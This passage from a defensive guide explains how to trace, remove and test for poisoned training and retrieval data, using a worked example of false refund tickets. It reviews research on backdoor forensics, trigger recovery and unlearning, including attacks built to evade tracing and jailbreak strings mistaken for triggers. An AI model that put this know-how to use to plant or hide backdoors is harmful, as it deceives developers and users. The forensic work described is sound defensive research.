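The investigators could still miss the attacker. Some training examples may come from the wiki page of 12 March, which lists the employee as its author. If they leave out account 7731, the model can still learn the rule from the wiki examples, and if they leave out the employee, it can learn it from the tickets, so neither removal changes the answer much. Baracaldo and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, a variant that avoids this problem by training a model on trusted data, then adding one source at a time to see which additions do harm.

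### Clustering examples and pruning the innocent ones

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, designed a method for neural networks that doesn't need provenance to form the groups. It starts from an input that the model got wrong and the wrong label it gave:

1. For each training example, calculate how the weights in the last layer would shift if the model unlearned that example.
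2. Split the examples into two clusters, so that those with similar shifts are together.
3. Make a copy of the model unlearn one cluster. A short extra training run teaches it to give every label the same probability for these examples, while keeping its answers for the rest.
4. Give the copy the original input. If it is at least as confident of the wrong label as before, treat the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
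5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when no more clusters can go.

The test in the fourth step uses the model's loss on the wrong label, which is low when the model is confident of that label:

cluster is innocent if: loss after unlearning ≤ loss before unlearning

In one test, the model initially gave the wrong label a probability of about 91% (a loss of 0.09). After the model unlearned an innocent cluster, that probability rose to 98% (a loss of 0.02). After it unlearned a poisoned cluster, the probability fell to 0.1% (a loss of 6.91). The gap is so wide that investigators don't need to measure it precisely.

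The table lists five of the nine combinations of attack and dataset that the researchers tried. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method found.

| Attack | Training examples | Precision | Recall | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on small pictures | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Optimised pattern on faces | 2,622,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
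| People wearing eyeglasses | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Invisible changes, correct labels | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Altered malware features | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The poisoned examples it missed seem to have had little effect. In the eyeglasses attack, removing only the missed pictures and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08% on average. Removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned pictures lowered it by 1.02%.

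Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They moved poisoned examples closer to clean ones, filled the gap between them with harmless "helper" examples, split the poison into two groups and combined two triggers. Most of these measures weakened the attack more than the tracing. With 10,000 helper examples, the attack on faces succeeded only 21% of the time instead of 99.8%, while precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%. (The researchers put the worst loss from any countermeasure at under 4%, but this one is 5.7 percentage points.)

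A model can mislabel an input without having been poisoned. The method treats an error as unrelated to poisoning if it can't set aside either cluster in the first round. In tests with ordinary mistakes and with inputs altered to fool a clean model, it never attributed the error to the training data. But an attacker might craft an input that makes an innocent supplier look guilty, so Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm any accusation and reliable provenance to support it.

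These were image and malware classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, while a language model can reply in countless ways. The method also needs the exact input, the model's weights and all the training data, so a company that has overwritten its training set can't use it.

### Influence estimates

An influence estimate gives each training example a score for its effect on one particular output. The ideal score would compare two training runs:

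influence of *z* on *t* = loss on *t* without *z* − loss on *t* with *z*

Here *z* is a training example and *t* is the event under investigation, such as the refund question with the false answer. A positive score means *z* made the false answer more likely.

To avoid retraining, researchers use gradients. An example's gradient is a list with one number per weight, which gives the change in the loss on that example if the weight increased slightly. During training, the program moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If it takes one small step on *z*, the loss on *t* falls by approximately

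η × ( *g*(*z*) · *g*(*t*) )

where *g* stands for the gradient, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A method called TracIn adds these products over several saved checkpoints:

*I*(*z*, *t*) = Σ η × ( *g*(*z*) · *g*(*t*) )

An example scores highly when it pushed the weights in the same direction as training on the false answer itself would have done.

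Suppose a model has only two weights, η is 1, and the gradient for the false refund answer is (3, 4). A poisoned example with gradient (2, 3) scores 3 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 18. An unusual but clean example with gradient (30, −10) scores 90 − 40 = 50, which is higher because its gradient is so large. Many methods therefore divide the score by the lengths of both gradients, so that only their directions matter. The poisoned example then scores 1.00 and the clean one 0.32.

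Storing gradients is a problem for large models. For a model with 7 billion weights, one gradient takes 28 GB at four bytes per number, so the gradients for 50,000 examples would take 1.4 million GB per checkpoint. Some methods use only the gradients from the last layers. Others multiply each gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which makes it shorter but roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. If 1,000 numbers per gradient are enough, the same 50,000 examples take 200 MB per checkpoint.

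The classic version, influence functions, also accounts for how the gradients themselves change, which requires much more calculation. When Shan and colleagues used it to trace a simple backdoor in small images, precision and recall were both below 69%. On a larger collection, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

### Tracing poison to a contributor

For an investigation, knowing who supplied the bad examples can be more useful than having a list of them. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, studied organisations that train a joint model without showing each other their data, as hospitals or banks might. Their system calculates an influence score for every example, averages the *k* highest scores for each contributor, and ranks the contributors:

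contributor's score = average of its *k* highest influence scores

An average over all of a contributor's examples would hide an attack that used only 0.1% of them. If *k* is too small, a few odd examples can dominate, and values below 16 worked less well on one set of pictures. A value of 32 worked well for several attacks.

UTrace has been compared with an approach that makes the model unlearn each contributor's data in turn and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. That approach has the same weakness as removing one source at a time. If two contributors supply the same poison, the wrong answer can persist after the model unlearns either one's data, because the other's still has its effect. An influence score based on gradient direction doesn't depend on how many copies of an example are in the data.

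In the main tests, one to four of the ten contributors who supplied small pictures were malicious. The researchers set the accusation threshold so that about 0.1% of contributors would exceed it when the model was trained on clean data. The table gives the share of malicious contributors that each approach found.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious | Unlearning, one malicious | Unlearning, four malicious |
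|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible trigger) | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation (wrong labels for one kind of picture) | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew (slight changes, correct labels) | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (hidden backdoor, correct labels) | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Unlearning appears to find every malicious contributor in BadNets attacks, but it also wrongly flagged 2.5% of the innocent contributors when one was malicious. Rose and colleagues then designed attacks against unlearning. When they added random labels to the poisoned pictures, unlearning found a single malicious contributor only 22% of the time, while UTrace did so more than 99% of the time. Nobody has tested UTrace as hard, and Rose and colleagues leave attacks designed against UTrace, their own system, to future work.

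UTrace ranked a malicious contributor first in every test of the Witches' Brew attack, although it rarely flagged anyone at the strict threshold. Investigators could therefore use the ranking to decide whose data to examine first, without treating it as proof.

Calculating on data that nobody may read is very slow. Preparing the gradients took 374 hours, or 1,372 hours with protection against servers that deviate from the protocol. Each trace then took between 44 and 217 seconds on a local network. The example company can read its own data, so it would avoid most of this computing time. It could treat each author account as a contributor with its own score, so the wiki page would not hide the ticket account.

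FLForensics is a related method for federated learning, in which contributors train on their own computers and send in changes to the model instead of data. Jia, Fang and colleagues designed it for cases where defences during training have failed, for instance because many contributors are malicious or their data differs widely (*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, 2025).

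### Finding poisoned examples in language models

Researchers first tested attribution in language models on facts rather than poisoned data. In the experiment described in *TRAK* (2023), they fine-tuned the language model mT5 on a collection of abstracts and picked out the facts it could state only afterwards. They then scored attribution methods by how well the methods found abstracts expressing each fact. This is a useful test of search, but an abstract can express a fact without being the one the model learned it from.

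More recent work uses planted poison, so the researchers know which examples a method should find. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, of which 250 (5%) contained a backdoor. They gave each method a question containing the trigger, along with the bad answer to it, and had the method rank all the training examples. For six older influence methods, only 4% to 8% of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned, about the same as random guessing would give. For the new method, RepT, the share was at least 99.7% on all three models.

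RepT compares training examples using the model's internal state instead of the gradients of its weights. For each example, it stores two lists of numbers from one layer. The first describes the model's state at the end of the prompt, and the second describes how that state would have to change to produce the first token of the response. Examples rank highest when their lists are most like those for the bad answer. According to the researchers, this works better than using weight gradients because an example's effect on billions of weights is thinly spread and noisy. RepT can also mark the words within an example that contributed most, which may reveal the trigger.

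The older methods were better at finding openly harmful examples. With the best of them, LESS, at least 90% of the ten highest-ranked examples were harmful, but only 24% to 29% of the top 250 were. An investigator could therefore use LESS to find a first lead, but not to find every harmful example.

The backdoor test favoured RepT in two ways. The researchers knew that there were 250 poisoned examples, whereas a real investigator would have a ranking of 50,000 examples and no obvious place to stop. The researchers' starting question and the poisoned examples also both contained the trigger, so similar wording may have made the match easier. Someone who already knows the trigger phrase might find the same examples with an ordinary text search.

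A company can't run RepT on a rented closed model, and many developers don't keep gradients. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, designed CodeTracer for this situation. It traces insecure code suggested by a programming assistant, using only the suggestion, the programmer's prompt and the fine-tuning data:

1. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour in a structured summary and picks out the malicious lines.
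2. A search by embedding finds the *K* training files with the most similar passage. It compares short passages, because a few bad lines would hardly affect the embedding of a whole file.
3. A language model compares each of these files with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe logic.

In most of the tests, the training data contained 20 poisoned files and 80,000 clean ones. If the language model in the last step wrongly flagged 1% of clean files, reading all of them would produce 800 false alarms. Reading only 200 files selected by the search would produce about two. But if the search leaves out a poisoned file, the last step can't recover it. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy against ten attacks, including two designed to evade CodeTracer. They assume that users report problems honestly and that the model was clean before fine-tuning.

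CodeTracer relies on the poisoned example resembling the bad output. This assumption is reasonable for insecure code and for a false refund rule. CodeTracer would fail on the number sequences that caused a student model to answer in French, because they contained no French.

### Matching the model's words to its training text

The simplest way to connect an answer to the training data is to look for the same words. The Allen Institute for AI built the best-known tool for this, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe as tracing outputs back to trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out how it works:

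1. Split the model's answer into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of tokens that also occurs somewhere in the training corpus.
3. Adjust the ends so that no run cuts a word in half.
4. Keep only the runs that aren't part of a longer one.

The second step is fast because the tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Because the list is sorted, each comparison halves the part left to search, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons. For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the tool matched passages such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in".

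A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the matching document caused the answer. Thousands of pages may contain the same sentence, and the model might have given the same answer without any one of them. The matching document may also mean the opposite of the answer. The assistant told the customer that she could have a refund "without proof of purchase", and those words would exactly match a genuine policy that the company gives no refunds without proof of purchase.

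Like the search for shared five-word sequences, OLMoTrace misses a false claim that the model repeats in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke the match, and the remaining fragments occurred in many other files.

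Text matching also requires the training corpus, which most commercial developers don't publish. The example company can search its own 50,000 examples in seconds, but it can't search its base model's training data. Searching its own examples for "refund" and "proof of purchase" would still be a sensible first step, because it takes almost no effort and produces a list short enough to read.

### When nobody knows the trigger

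The methods above start from a bad answer that someone has seen. Sometimes a company has only a warning, such as a report that one of its suppliers sold poisoned data, and has to find out whether its model contains a backdoor.

*ToxScreen* (2026) is a set of deliberately poisoned models for testing whether investigators can recover the trigger. One method tries a list of candidate strings and ranks them by how often they set off the bad behaviour. It recovered the trigger whenever the backdoor worked. Three methods that use gradients to construct a prompt never recovered the trigger. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that bypass a model's safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor. An investigator could easily mistake a jailbreak for a planted trigger.

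A search through candidate triggers can work only if the real trigger is on the list and the investigators know what bad behaviour to look for. The example company could use its provenance records to list phrases that occur in several training examples from one account but hardly anywhere else. Testing 5,000 such phrases on 20 questions each would take 100,000 replies, which is practical for a small model. A trigger that depends on meaning, such as the year 1984 in the Terminator experiment, might not appear in the data as a phrase, so the list could miss it.

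Poisoning may also leave indirect signs. Some of the poisoned models in *ToxScreen* had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak in general. Such changes can have other causes, so they justify only a closer look at the data.

Reconstructing triggers has had mixed results in image classifiers too. Shan and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a small pattern that could be the trigger, and then searched the training pictures for that pattern. Their method had a precision of 91% to 99% against three attacks that used patterns added by computer, but it found no trigger for the eyeglasses and malware attacks.

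### Combining attribution with lineage

Suppose the example company has a detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent examples. The company's lineage links show that 18 of the 50,000 examples used on 1 May descend from account 7731. The investigators can run the detector on the whole training set or only on those 18:

whole set: 49,982 × 0.01 ≈ 500 innocent examples flagged

18 examples: 18 × 0.01 = 0.18 innocent examples flagged, at most

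If all 18 examples are poisoned and the detector finds every one, a search of the whole set flags about 518 examples, of which only 3.5% are poisoned. If the detector searches only those 18 and none is poisoned, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17%.

A detector with excellent published results can have the same difficulty. In the first Poison Forensics test in the table, 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures were poisoned. Given its precision and recall, the detector must have flagged about 25 of the 45,000 clean pictures, a false-alarm rate of 0.055%. At that rate, it would flag about 28 innocent examples in the company's training set. If it also found all 18 poisoned ones, its precision would be 39% instead of 99.5%, because far fewer examples are poisoned.

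Narrowing the search doesn't help a detector find poisoned examples it would otherwise miss. With only 18 examples, investigators should read them all and may not need a detector. Lineage records save more work when the suspect is a contractor who supplied 5,000 examples, too many to read closely. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 50 of those, which people can check by hand.

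But investigators first need a way to identify the account. In this case they could use the retrieval log, because the same false tickets were in both the index and the training set. If the attacker had reached only the training data, they would have had no list of chunks to start from. Investigators might also stop too early, because the 18 examples would not include any from a second attacker. They would also not include any drawn from the wiki page, unless the company had stored the inferred link between the page and the tickets.

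The investigators can also use the records to look for these by running the detector on the whole set and counting the flagged examples for each account. An innocent account with 18 examples would have 0.18 flagged on average. Even if the detector finds only half of the attacker's examples, account 7731 would have nine. Chance alone would almost never give an innocent account that many, but if 50,000 examples were divided evenly among accounts of 18, about two innocent accounts would have three or more flagged. Real false alarms also tend to cluster, because one person often writes many similar examples. A high count is therefore a reason to read an account's examples, but it doesn't prove that the owner is an attacker.

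Once the investigators have a list of suspicious examples, they can test it by training the model once more without them. They keep the other settings the same and ask the new model about refunds in several different ways. If it no longer gives the false answer, the examples on the list were probably necessary for it. If it still does, the model is learning the rule from examples they haven't found yet, and the wiki page is the next place to look.

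## Finding everything affected and repairing it

By the evening of 20 May, the investigators know that account 7731 supplied the false refund rule and that both the search index and the May model contain it. They now have to find everything made from the account's 30 tickets and repair it without destroying the evidence. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), written for security staff who don't specialise in AI, covers this stage of an incident, as does the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). For a poisoned corpus, the work can follow this order:

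1. Copy the evidence before deleting anything.
2. Trace forward from the hostile source.
3. Sort the results into confirmed, suspected and cleared.
4. Quarantine everything that isn't cleared.
5. Purge the bad items from every place that holds them.
6. Repair or replace the affected models.
7. Test the repaired system.
8. Report to customers, suppliers and, where the law requires it, regulators.

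If chunks are already known to be false, the company should hide them from searches at once instead of waiting for the fourth step. It can do this because the investigators have already saved a snapshot of the index.

### Preserving the evidence

The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to make forensic copies before they contain an attack, including the state of the search index and the model's weights. The investigators saved the index and the May model before replaying the wrong answer, so the example company still has to copy:

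- the event log and the signed roots
- the answer log since 4 March
- the April and May training sets with their manifests
- the base model and the models of 1 March and 1 April
- the history of wiki page 3120 and the login records of account 7731

The company should hash each copy, note who made it and when, and keep it in storage where nobody can alter it.

Copying the index before deleting the suspect chunks may expose customers to more false answers, but for this company the delay is short. A system that copies 100 MB a second can save the 16 GB of embeddings in under three minutes. A company with a far larger index can mark the suspect chunks as hidden, which removes them from search results but keeps them for the investigators.

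The evidence can also contaminate the system again. If an investigator quotes the false rule in an incident report on the company wiki, the connector will copy the report into the index that night, with a trusted employee as its author. Incident notes therefore belong in a system that no connector reads.

### Tracing forward from one account

The forward-trace program starts with everything account 7731 wrote and looks up everything derived from those items. It then repeats the lookup on each new set of results until it finds nothing new.

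```
account 7731
  30 tickets
    120 chunks in the search index
    wiki page 3120, revision 9      (inferred link)
      4 chunks in the search index
    18 fine-tuning examples
      April training set  ->  April model
      May training set    ->  May model
```

The trace reaches the wiki page only because the company stored the link it had inferred from the matching wording. No fine-tuning example comes from that page, and none of the May examples lists the April model as an author. Staff compiled the 18 examples in March, and the company carried them over unchanged into the May set, so the April and May models are both affected. The 1 March model isn't, because the company trained it two days before the attacker opened the first ticket.

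The investigators should also trace the answers that customers received. At 10,000 questions a day, the log from 4 March to 20 May has 780,000 entries and takes up about 1.6 GB. A program can search it for the 124 chunk identifiers in minutes. This search finds only answers for which the assistant retrieved one of those chunks. Since 1 April, the model could also have repeated the rule from its training, so the investigators have to search the text of later replies for refund promises as well.

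With only a record for each dataset, the same trace would have gone badly wrong:

| Result | Dataset records only | Item and chunk records |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets to examine | 900,000 | 30 |
| Ticket chunks to examine | About 3,600,000 | 120 |
| Wiki page with the pasted rule | Missed | Found, with its 4 chunks |
| Fine-tuning examples | Every example drawn from tickets | 18 |
| Models under suspicion | All three, because all used tickets | April and May |

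Without item records, the company might still have found many of the bad chunks by searching for the rule's wording while they were still in the index. But it couldn't have shown when the account first wrote anything, so it would have had no grounds for trusting the 1 March model.

### Confirmed, suspected and cleared

An item can be on the trace without being false. For example, three of the four wiki chunks contain only the employee's own text. The investigators therefore give each item one of three labels and update the label as they learn more.

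| Label | Meaning | Items in the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Someone has read the rule in the item, or the model repeats it in tests | 31 chunks, 18 examples, the May model |
| Suspected | The lineage leads there, but nobody has checked yet | 90 other ticket chunks, 3 other wiki chunks, the April model |
| Cleared | Someone has checked and recorded the reason | The packing page, the 1 March model |

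The April model moves to "confirmed" as soon as it gives the false answer without any chunks. The three wiki chunks move to "cleared" after someone reads them. The other 90 ticket chunks may contain nothing false, but they come from a hostile account and no customer needs them, so the company can remove them without determining whether they do. For each cleared item, the record should include the reason and the name of the person who cleared it, because a second hostile account might be discovered later.

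The assistant can't use a quarantined item, but the company still has it. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample procedure for a poisoned retrieval system, the operator temporarily removes the item from the index, a person reviews it, and the operator regenerates the embeddings for whatever passes the review. If the investigators had quarantined page 3120 by mistake, they could have put it back within minutes.

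### Every place a purge has to reach

An item's text is usually stored in other places besides the index. Each place needs its own check, because a missed copy shows up differently in each one. OWASP includes "full-chain erasure" among the twelve design patterns in its data security guidance.

| Place | What to remove | Sign of a missed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Source system | The pasted passage on page 3120 (the tickets are already gone) | The text returns to the index after the next sync |
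| Connector's stored files and parsed text | 30 tickets, and revision 9 of the page | The text returns when engineers rebuild the index |
| Search index | 120 ticket chunks and the 4 chunks of revision 9 | New answer logs list the old chunk identifiers |
| Caches | Saved answers and saved search results | A customer receives the old answer word for word |
| Training sets | 18 examples, including any copies waiting for June | The June model gives the false answer without chunks |
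| Test sets | Questions whose expected answer is the false rule | The repaired model scores worse than the poisoned one |
| Backups | Everything above | The rule reappears after a restore, possibly months later |

The employee deletes the pasted passage, and the wiki saves the page as revision 10. The connector then replaces all four of the page's chunks, so the three harmless ones don't need separate treatment.

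Backups are the hardest to clean, because many backup systems can't remove one item from an archive. The company can keep a removal list with the identifiers and hashes of the bad items and apply it whenever someone restores a backup. The connectors should check new items against the same list. The list also needs hashes of the rule's five-word sequences, so that the check can detect the rule if the attacker pastes it into a longer ticket.

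The evidence copies are the only exception to the purge. The company must keep them out of every folder that a connector or training job reads, and should set a date for deleting them.

### Rolling back and retraining

OWASP says a company can recover from a compromised model by retiring it, rolling back to a known good version, retraining it on verified data, or temporarily restricting its use or filtering its output. The realistic choices for the example company are rollback and retraining. Vendors and researchers often propose a third option, machine unlearning.

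| | Roll back to 1 March | Retrain without the 18 examples | Unlearn the 18 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes | One training run | Usually less than a full run, plus extra testing |
| What the company loses | Two months of updates | 18 examples | Possibly accuracy on other questions |
| What it needs | A saved clean model | The base model, the saved May set and its settings | The May model and a list of the bad examples |
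| If the list of examples is incomplete | No harm from anything that arrived after 1 March | The rule may survive | The rule may survive |

Rollback works best as an immediate measure. The 1 March model can answer customers the same evening while the company prepares a better one. The restored model still reads from the search index, so it would repeat the false rule if the company hadn't hidden the chunks first.

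Retraining on the other 49,982 examples in the May set then restores the two months of updates. One run is enough because the company starts from the base model every month. If it had continued from the previous month's model, the May model would have kept whatever the April model learned, and the company would have to return to the 1 March model and repeat both months.

### Whether unlearning removes poison

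Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Retraining without the examples does this exactly, but it is often impractical for very large models. Researchers have designed approximate methods that adjust the existing model with a fraction of the computation.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of these methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave every method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which few real investigators would have, and a relatively large computing budget. The attacks were of four kinds:

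- Targeted attacks made an image classifier mislabel particular pictures.
- A backdoor made a language model misjudge the sentiment of texts that contained a trigger word, such as "Disney".
- Indiscriminate attacks lowered an image classifier's accuracy in general.
- A harmless attack added random noise to training examples, so that the researchers could measure how much of it the model retained.

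None of the eight methods removed the effects of all the attacks. A method's success depended on the attack and the task, so a good result against one kind of poison is weak evidence that the method will work against another. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining.

The noise test also gives companies a way to check a claim that a model has unlearned something. The researchers store the noise they add to each example. After training, they calculate a score for each one:

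score = ( *g* · ξ ) / ( ε × length of *g* )

Here ξ is the stored noise and ε is its standard deviation. The gradient *g* describes how the model's loss on the original, clean example would change if each part of the example changed slightly. The scores average about 0, with a standard deviation of 1, if the model retains no trace of the noise, and average higher if it does. Suppose 900 noisy examples have an average score of 0.2 after unlearning. The standard error is 1 / √900 = 0.033, so the average is six standard errors above zero, and unlearning has clearly not removed every trace of the noise.

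This takes one training run, while the most sensitive older tests require hundreds of comparison models. Checking whether the model now does badly on the removed examples is simpler but can mislead. A model may handle an ordinary example well without ever having seen it, and it can do badly on an example while retaining information about it.

Other researchers have reported better results. In *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a method based on gradient projection recovered much of an image classifier's accuracy after an attacker had flipped labels, even with half of the examples poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) tested projected-gradient unlearning on the same collection of small images, but with a different network. The method failed to maintain accuracy when the poisoned share of the training set rose from 5% to 10% (2,500 to 5,000 images). How well unlearning worked in *MUBox*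 again varied with the type of attack and its settings. Recovering overall accuracy is also easier than removing a backdoor, which hardly affects accuracy.

All of these experiments assumed that the developer had identified the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the developer has found only part of it. Two leading methods failed to remove a backdoor trigger unless the developer had found at least 80% of the poisoned examples, and even then they had limited success. Retraining has the same weakness, because any poisoned examples left in the data can plant the backdoor again. The repair therefore depends on how complete the forward trace was, whichever method a company chooses.

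Researchers have since proposed unlearning methods specifically for backdoors, including *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026). The example company has no reason to try one, because a single fine-tuning run solves its problem. Unlearning is more attractive to a developer who would have to repeat months of pre-training, or who no longer has the original data.

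### Testing the repair

The investigators ask the new model about refunds in many different wordings, both with retrieved chunks and without. A few correct replies prove little, because a model that gives the false answer once in a hundred times would usually pass. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false answer in 300 independent replies would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

300 clean replies rule out a false-promise rate of 1% or more with about 95% confidence. If customers ask 100 questions about refunds a day, a rate just below 1% could still mean nearly one false promise a day. The company may therefore want 3,000 clean replies, which would lower the limit to about 0.1%. These tests cover only the refund rule.

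The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends trying to reproduce the attack. Staff can open a ticket on a test copy of the system, with the false rule in new wording, and follow it through the connector. If the assistant repeats the rule the next morning, the company has removed this attacker's text, but false text can still get in the same way.

### Suppliers, customers and the law

A company that rents its model can't copy the weights or retrain the model. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that an AI vendor's contract may not mention forensic cooperation. In that case, the customer has no agreed right to logs, details of the training data or the version of the model that gave the wrong answer. Legal 500 advises companies to check their contracts for duties to cooperate and to cover attacks that arrive through a supplier.

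OWASP suggests that contracts require the vendor to report breaches and to document the model's origin and training data. After an attack, the customer should ask the vendor for the cause and for a written statement of what it has repaired, then compare the replacement model's behaviour with earlier results. Agreeing on how long the vendor keeps old model versions would also help, so that investigators can replay a wrong answer.

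Whether a company has to notify a regulator is often unclear. Breach laws usually apply when someone has obtained personal information without permission, and a poisoning attacker may not have obtained anything. According to Legal 500, existing rules give little guidance, so a company risks reporting too much or too little. Legal 500 recommends working out in advance which authorities might need to know and practising the decision.

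Customers who received the false answer are a more immediate concern. OWASP describes how Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. Nobody had poisoned that chatbot, but a company whose assistant promises full refunds could face similar claims. The company can identify which customers to contact from the forward trace through the answer log.

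### The recall of LAION-5B

The best-documented recall of a public AI dataset, LAION-5B, involved illegal content rather than poisoning. The dataset is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to web images, each with a caption. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. The non-profit LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

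LAION identified the bad links using hashes it had computed for another purpose. It had hashed every picture in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues showed how attackers could replace the pictures behind listed addresses. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so LAION (2024) could compare its hashes with theirs without opening a link or looking at a picture. Its published log gives the date and result of each comparison.

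| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

These matches add up to 2,861, but LAION removed 2,236 links, presumably because some appeared in more than one comparison. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on links to material its partners knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. Because hash matching can't find pictures that nobody has reported, LAION also used its own filters, which removed about 65 million other entries from one version of the dataset and 176 million from a stricter one.

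Many people already had copies of the original list. LAION asked them to delete their copies or clean them by removing every entry missing from the new version. The removed entries include tens of millions of harmless links, so comparing the versions doesn't reveal which few lead to illegal material. A company that recalls poisoned data could use the same method to avoid revealing which entries contain the attacker's text.

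The recall took over eight months, and it couldn't change models that developers had already trained. David Thiel, who led the Stanford research, called for withdrawing the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford had identified an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. It remained easy to obtain until Runway ML removed it in late August 2024, and anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

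LAION also had little time to prepare, because it learned of the findings from journalists one day before Stanford published them. It now asks people who download the dataset for their affiliation, which would help it contact users directly in another recall.

### Lineage in real poisoning cases

There seems to be no public report of investigators using lineage records to find and remove affected data after a real poisoning incident. The main real example in OWASP's guide is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users bombarded it with extremist messages, it began to post hateful ones within hours, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. The guide doesn't describe anyone tracing particular messages through the system. Four of the Coalition for Secure AI's five case studies are attacks demonstrated by researchers, and the fifth is the Capital One data breach, which didn't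 involve poisoning.

The public evidence that lineage helps after an attack comes from experiments and from comparable cases such as LAION-5B. Companies may also use lineage this way without publishing it, especially when a report would draw attention to a weakness. A company can't yet learn from others' experience whether its records are good enough, so it has to test them itself.

### A rehearsal with harmless items

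The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises as well as practical drills in which teams measure their response times. Practical drills are more useful for provenance records, because people discussing an attack tend to assume that the database links work.

The example company could plant 20 items about a fictional kettle: ten tickets from an outside test account, five wiki pages and five files on the shared drive. Access lists would hide the items from everyone except the testers. An employee would paste one ticket into another wiki page, and engineers would add five examples about the kettle to a copy of the training set, then train a test model that no customer would use. A colleague who wasn't involved would receive one wrong answer about the kettle and have to find the rest of the planted material.

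| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of chunks that resolve to a source revision | Chunks whose recorded revision opens and contains the same text, divided by all chunks checked |
| Time to list affected models | From the moment the team learns the account number until it has a complete and correct list |
| Delay before deletions reach the index | From deletion at the source until the search no longer returns the item |

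The company should measure the share of chunks with working links separately for each connector, because an overall figure can hide a failure in one of them. Files from the shared drive make up 6% of the company's items, so if all their chunks' links were broken and all the others worked, the overall result would still be about 94%. The company should therefore check a random sample from the whole index as well as the planted items. In a sample of 400 chunks from one connector, a result of 95% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

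The team needs to list the affected models correctly as well as quickly. The organisers know that the test model was trained on the kettle examples and that the customers' model wasn't, so they can count both the affected models the team missed and the unaffected models it wrongly included. They should also note whether the team found the pasted ticket, since finding it depends on an inferred link.

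Testers measure the deletion delay by deleting the planted items from all three sources and repeating the search every hour. The longest delay matters more than the average, because an attacker's text may be in the slowest source. If the example company had run this test in February, the planted tickets would have stayed in the index night after night. Someone would then have discovered, before the attacker opened the first false ticket, that full syncs of the ticket system were off.

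Finally, the team purges everything about the kettle, restores last week's backup on a test system and searches for the kettle's name. Any result points to a copy that the purge missed and would also have missed in a real attack.
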